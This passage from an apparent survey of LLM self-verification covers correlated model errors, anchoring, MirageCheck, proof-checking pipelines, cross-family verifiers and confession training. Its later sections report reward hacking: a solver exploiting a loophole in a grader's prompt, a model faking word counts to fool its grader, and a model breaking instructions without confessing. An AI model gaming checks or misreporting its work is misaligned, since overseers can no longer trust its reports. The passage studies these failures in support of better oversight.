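Different models can lack the same knowledge or have learned the same falsehood. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote could explain part of that gap, but the agreement on wrong options shows that the errors were far from random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*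 (2025) also found that models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they come from the same developer or are both accurate. Some blind spots may therefore come from widely available text or misleading questions, rather than from anything specific to one model.

### Anchoring on the proposed answer

Anchoring means that seeing an answer biases the verifier's judgement towards it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of models that investigate before they judge, suggests two ways a prior cue could have this effect. The judge may stop looking once it finds weak support for the cue, or it may reinterpret evidence against it. According to the study, the effect should be weaker where a narrow test settles the matter, such as running a program, because the judge then has a clear result to weigh against the cue.

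Jin and colleagues' hiding experiment limits how much anchoring can explain in their models. When a model gives the same wrong answer without seeing its first attempt, anchoring isn't needed to explain why it accepts that answer. Seeing the first attempt could have made the difference only for the errors that did not recur, which were about a quarter of the total.

The evidence for anchoring is better on questions where the model's answer changes. Phi-4 usually approved both of its conflicting answers, even though its knowledge of the image was the same both times and only the proposed answer had changed. But a verifier that accepts almost any plausible answer would do the same, so the experiment cannot distinguish anchoring from a lenient threshold.

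### Familiar text and training

Models may prefer their own answers because they favour text they find easy to predict, and this familiarity explanation of self-preference could also account for own-error dependence. Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers accept more errors from models whose solutions resemble their own is consistent with this. But two models that write similar solutions probably also know similar things and make similar mistakes, so the correlation cannot show whether the verifier responds to the wording or to the claim. A "yes" or "no" answer has hardly any wording to recognise, so comparing own-error dependence on yes-or-no answers and longer answers would help to separate the two effects.

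The last of the four explanations is training that rewards agreement. A model that learned to agree with users might also approve any answer a user asks it to check, even if the user gives no opinion. This is plausible but has the least direct support of the four. As earlier sections described, base models already defer to claims in a prompt, and later training had little effect on judgements of hotel reviews.

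Training that doesn't reward agreement can also affect self-verification. Lu and colleagues found that training Qwen models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They suggest that such models gain less from a separate check because they already check their work while solving the problem. This would fit the blind-spot calculation, because if a model has already removed the errors it can catch, it will accept most of the remaining ones when it checks again.

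### What a new prompt can change

Some of these causes lie in the model itself, so any check by the same model inherits them. Others depend on the prompt. The table shows what should happen to each cause when the same model checks an answer in a fresh context or solves the question without seeing the answer. The last column gives an experiment that could isolate the cause.

| Possible cause | Fresh context, answer visible | Answer hidden | Experiment to isolate it |
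|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Remains | Remains | Supply the fact that decides the question |
| Anchoring on the proposed answer | Remains | Disappears | Show different wrong answers to the same question |
| Familiar text | Remains | Disappears, but the model may write the same text again | Reword the answer without changing its claim |
| Training that rewards agreement | Remains | Has no proposed answer to act on | Train two copies of a model, rewarding agreement in only one |

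A fresh context alone removes none of the four, which helps explain why VeriMap's verifiers were so lenient. Hiding the answer removes more, but the model then has to solve the whole problem again, which takes away the main advantage of verification. With an equation, for example, the model could no longer do the easy check of substituting the answer.

The causes can also combine. A model may have only weak evidence for the right answer, and accept a plausible wrong one that it would reject if it looked for a specific contradiction. Missing knowledge and anchoring would then both contribute, and a better prompt could help without adding any facts. Jin and colleagues tried such a prompt in an exploratory test. When a second attempt disagreed with an accepted answer, the model had to describe the visual detail that would decide between them, without seeing either answer. The test withdrew approval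 from 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The same model could therefore find some of the errors it had approved, but it still missed most of them.

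## Which checks catch the errors that self-verification misses?

Asking a model to recheck its answer adds little when the model tends to repeat its errors. A better check needs something the first attempt lacked, such as a narrower question, a different model, training in finding faults, or evidence that doesn't come from a model.

| Remedy | What it adds | Main cost | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
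| Redesigned check by the same model | A narrower question, often with the proposed answer hidden | Several more requests per answer | Those caused by missing knowledge |
| A different model | Different knowledge and habits | A second model, preferably a strong one | Those both models make |
| Training | Skill at finding faults, or a reason to report them | Expert labels and large training runs | Those the training signal also misses |
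| Outside evidence | A result that doesn't depend on a model's opinion | Writing tests, finding sources or formalising the claim | Those the test, source or formal statement doesn't cover |

### Narrower questions for the same model

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that could expose mistakes in the draft, answers them and then revises the draft. In the factored version, the model answers each question separately, so the draft has less influence on the answers. For example, to check whether India was the largest rice producer in 2020, it could ask itself how much rice India and China each grew.

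A model that guessed "India" might then recall figures that contradict that answer. But if it recalls the wrong figures, the check will confirm the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) attributes this weakness to the method's reliance on the model's own knowledge.

Jin and colleagues developed a more tightly controlled check, called MirageCheck, for medical images. It applies only to answers that the model has already accepted in an ordinary check. The model first answers the question again in a fresh context, which produces a rival answer. Suppose the accepted answer places a tumour in the left lung and the rival places it in the right. The check then has three steps:

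1. Contrast: the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question about the visible difference between them, such as which side the tumour is on.
2. Measure: the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It records what it observes.
3. Bind: the model sees the recorded observation and both answers in random order, without knowing which one it originally accepted. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

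If the model picks the rival answer, the original loses its approval. The rival doesn't have to be right, because it only determines what to look for.

The table compares MirageCheck with the plain check from VeriMap. The shares of right answers accepted are calculated from the published balanced accuracies.

| Model | Wrong answers accepted, plain check | Wrong answers accepted, MirageCheck | Right answers accepted, plain check | Right answers accepted, MirageCheck |
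|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 46.4% | 37.6% | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.5% | 29.1% | 70.3% | 54.1% |
| Lingshu | 66.8% | 27.7% | 80.2% | 52.1% |
| MedGemma | 77.4% | 51.8% | 83.1% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-4 | 86.9% | 55.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |
| HuatuoGPT | 91.9% | 67.0% | 97.2% | 77.5% |
| Average | 71.0% | 44.8% | 81.4% | 64.5% |

In the strongest competing method, the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer. This method had an average false acceptance rate of 59.4%, and MirageCheck's rate was 14.6 points lower. Jin and colleagues also report average rates of 58.9% for the competing method and 39.5% for MirageCheck, a gap of 19.4 points, although both pairs of averages should cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. The 14.6-point gap is safer to cite because it comes from the results that match the audit's 71.0%.

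Much of the improvement came from the models becoming stricter overall, since they also rejected more right answers. But they also became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Balanced accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.9%, and by the earlier calculation the plain check could have reached only about 57% with an ideal threshold. If 41% of answers start out right, about 50% of those that pass MirageCheck would be right, compared with 45% after the plain check.

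Jin and colleagues tested parts of the method on pathology questions. Removing the Contrast step raised the false acceptance rate from 53.0% to 72.4%. Letting the model see both answers while it examined the image raised the rate by only 3.0 points. Asking the narrower question seems to matter more than hiding the answers.

MirageCheck needs about nine requests per answer. Jin and colleagues tested whether nine ordinary checks would do as well by taking a majority vote over nine plain verdicts. The vote accepted 76.0% of wrong answers on two datasets, compared with 55.8% for MirageCheck. But they ran the model without randomness, so the nine verdicts were probably near-copies of one another, and more varied checks might have done better.

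MirageCheck also failed on the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, where its balanced accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 52.0% for the plain check. A narrower question cannot help much if the model can't interpret what it is shown. The method also cannot recover a correct answer that the first check rejected.

### Same-model checking of olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs provide the best evidence that a model can correct its own work. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Under a separate prompt, the same model checked each solution and reported critical errors and gaps in the argument. It then revised the solution in response to the report, and the cycle repeated. The pipeline accepted a solution only if it passed the check five times.

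The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. In an independent test by MathArena on a university competition, the pipeline scored 94.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

Picking the best of 32 solutions is already a form of self-verification, so selection alone was not enough. Revising a solution in response to specific objections probably contributed more. The pipeline also gave each model more time to work on a problem, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of extra time from the benefit of checking.

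Huang and Yang report from experience that the verifier seldom missed a critical error, but they did not measure its error rates. Results on 30 harder problems, cited in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), contradict that impression. The pipeline's own grader gave solutions to 28 of the problems a perfect score five times in a row, but most of those solutions were completely wrong, and expert graders gave the pipeline 24%.

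Dang and colleagues call this failure a cognitive well. Each revision removes flaws the grader can find, until the solution passes whether or not it is sound. Further checks by the same grader then add little, as in the blind-spot calculation. Dang and colleagues also found a more specific cause in this case: the solver was exploiting a logical loophole in the grader's prompt, which all five checks shared.

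Their remedy resembles MirageCheck. When a solution stalls, the model picks out unproved claims that the solution depends on, such as that a certain sequence never repeats. Fresh copies of the model, which have not seen the solution, then try to prove each claim and its opposite. If a copy proves that the sequence does repeat, the model receives that proof for its next attempt and can abandon the faulty idea. Asking for both proofs also avoids a problem seen in BrokenMath, where asking models to prove a statement led them to assume it was true.

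When both systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert graders scored this approach more than twice as high as Huang and Yang's, and it ran at less than a tenth of the cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 87.6% at about $9 per problem. That score came from an automatic grader with access to reference solutions, which agreed closely with human experts on the two runs that experts graded. The model still has to judge the proofs of the smaller claims, but each proof is shorter and comes without the surrounding argument that made the claim look plausible.

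Checking a proof one step at a time can also help. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared four checking methods on 21 proofs. Three ordinary methods missed the flawed statements in the invalid proofs and raised baseless objections to valid ones. The fourth, which checked every step, found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and confirmed 8 of the 11 valid ones, leaving three unconfirmed because they relied on unstated conventions. The sample is small. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), which tested 20 models, still describes olympiad-level verification as difficult and unstable.

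### A verifier from another family

A fresh context does not make the verifier independent. *QED* (2026), which presents a system for proving open problems, reports that early versions used separate calls to the same model to write and check proofs. The verifier often missed subtle flaws in the model's own proofs, so the developers switched to a more independent verification stage.

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of self-verification, verification within a family and cross-family verification. They tested 37 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Of these, 21 were post-trained models, 12 were Qwen base models and four were Llama base models, which appear in the full list but not in the description of the setup.

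The models worked on nine benchmarks:

- Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions)
- two sets of school and competition mathematics problems
- four sets of questions on common sense, natural science and social science

On average, verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

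These averages may exaggerate the advantage of using a verifier from a different family, at least for strong verifiers. When a strong model checks itself, it judges a strong model's errors, which are often hard to spot. Many of the models it checks from other families are weaker and make more errors, which leaves more for it to remove. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a gain of 20.4 points if the generator is right half the time, but only 5.5 points if it is right 90% of the time. VeriMap's regression adjusts for such differences, so it is better evidence that how well a model verifies answers depends on whether the errors are its own. To choose a verifier for a particular generator, a developer should compare candidates on that generator's answers.

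The definition of a family may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues count a base model and the chat model built from it as separate families. Their DeepSeek models are also Qwen models further trained on output from DeepSeek R1. Some cross-family pairs therefore share much of their training, so the averages may understate how much an unrelated verifier helps.

Newer models may also gain little from self-verification because they already check their work while solving a problem. To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases show that a model paused to reconsider, but not that it corrected anything. Both this earlier checking and a bias towards familiar solutions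 could limit the gains from self-verification.

In all three arrangements, gains were larger for Sudoku, 3SAT and the mathematics problems than for factual questions. A different model helps with factual questions mainly if it has information that the generator lacks.

Different models make the same mistakes more often than the number of competing companies might suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

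On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation increased agreement by 5.5 points. Replacing a weak verifier from the same company with a strong one from another company may therefore increase the overlap in errors. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link with accuracy, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Even so, using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

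A strong verifier can still help despite this overlap. Rajput and colleagues had OpenAI models check a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, so using a verifier from a different model family was not enough. GPT-4.1, which could solve most of the problems itself, accepted only about 5%.

GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it also rejected about 15% of the right ones. About 96% of the answers it accepted would be right, up from 61% without a check. Rajput and colleagues object that the stronger model would then have to replace nearly half of the answers, which defeats the purpose of using a cheap generator. But even a perfect verifier would reject 39%, so most of these replacements are due to the generator's errors rather than the verifier's.

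Several verifiers can also help if they miss different errors. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, a system improved by training on the answers its verifier rejected, but its final error rate was still 25%. When any of four verifiers with independent blind spots could reject an answer, the rate fell to 14%. Real verifiers would probably help less, because their blind spots overlap.

### Training a model to find its own faults

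A separate verifier can catch errors that a model misses when it checks its own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The model tended to call its proof correct even when a verifier trained to assess proofs easily found flaws.

To build that verifier, mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier earned more reward the closer its own score came to theirs, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1. Those ratings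 came from the meta-verifier itself, so they may overstate the improvement.

The generator then learned to write proofs and assess them honestly. For responses in the required format,

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-assessment).

A fatally flawed proof gets a proof score of 0. If the model claims that the proof is perfect, its reward is also 0, but if it admits the flaw and explains it well, the reward can reach 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes, and by admitting any it can't fix.

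However, the verifier supplies the proof score, so if it misses the flaws in a proof, both the proof and the false claim that it is correct earn full reward. To catch subtler flaws, Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge. In the last two rounds, all the labels came from repeated checks by the models instead of from humans, and the researchers found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

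In the final system, a single model wrote the proofs and checked each one 64 times. It solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these results. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed, it usually identified the real flaws in its work. This is strong evidence that training can make self-verification work on difficult material, but Dang and colleagues estimate that the full search could cost $3,000 per problem.

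These competitions took place before the model's release, so its training data may have included some of the problems. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) avoided this concern by officially entering IMO 2026 with three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. They followed much of the DeepSeek design but dropped the reward for self-assessment and relied on separate checks. To pass, a proof needed a perfect score in all 16 checks, eight by each of two specially trained versions.

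The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal threshold. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The verifiers had estimated about 32 because they gave the two failed problems about 4 of the 14 available points instead of 2, so they largely recognised which proofs had failed. A separate panel of models later made the same overestimate, and Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models shared a blind spot. The six submitted proofs took about 1,464 hours of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and the full run took 4,800.

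### Confessions

A model can also misreport its work even when it has the information to report it accurately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method for such cases. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, which reports which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and what the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating and gets more for admitting it.

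Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty should be easier to learn in a confession than in the answer itself. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, however, the model can point to the trick it used, which the grader can easily confirm. If the grader accepts this admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average than a lie that works half the time.

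In one experiment that supports this argument, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of a given length, using a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to trick the grader by putting false word counts next to its sentences. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those in which it misbehaved, so it isn't comparable to a false acceptance rate. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

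Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model had not detected. The method does little for errors caused by missing knowledge, because a model that has wrongly learned that India grew the most rice has no error it can report. Barak and colleagues also warn that a confession may not reveal problems that developers didn't think to ask about. However, the model confesses in the original conversation, where it has access to its internal states from when it wrote the answer, and a verifier in a fresh context does not. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested how much this access helps.

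### Evidence from outside the model

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can expose an error no matter how confident the model is. But a program can pass every test without doing what the user wanted, and Barak and colleagues use this case to illustrate how models cheat on hard tasks. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

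For a factual question, a model can consult a source. A table of rice production would show whether India or China produced more in 2020, even if the model misremembered the answer. The model still has to find a reliable table, read the right year and act on what it finds. Jin and colleagues' experiment with coordinates showed that models don't automatically take that last step.

Developers who can't check every answer against outside evidence can still check a sample. In Rajput and colleagues' training loop, the verifier estimated an error rate of only 3%, but the true rate was 14%. Checking 200 random answers against an answer key would have measured the true rate to within about five points, enough to reveal the problem. Random checks are less useful for correcting errors. In the simulation, checking 40% of the answers at random and training on the corrections lowered the final error rate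 only from 25% to 22%, because most of the checks fell on answers outside the verifier's blind spot.

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. Lean, for example, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed logical rules, so the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, together finished one point below the gold medal threshold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Huang and Yang call a proof that passes Lean's check "irrefutably sound", but note that formal proofs are long and that most mathematicians need special training to read them.

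Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the intended claim. For example, Lean accepts a proof that some natural number *n* satisfies *n* − 1 = *n*, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic. Natural numbers in Lean cannot go below zero, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0, and the statement is true for *n* = 0. The proof contains no error, but someone who assumes ordinary subtraction would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

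Because of the same gap, a model can misread a problem, translate its misreading into Lean and prove the result, and the proof will pass. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. That is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but if the same model makes the comparison, it may misread the problem again.
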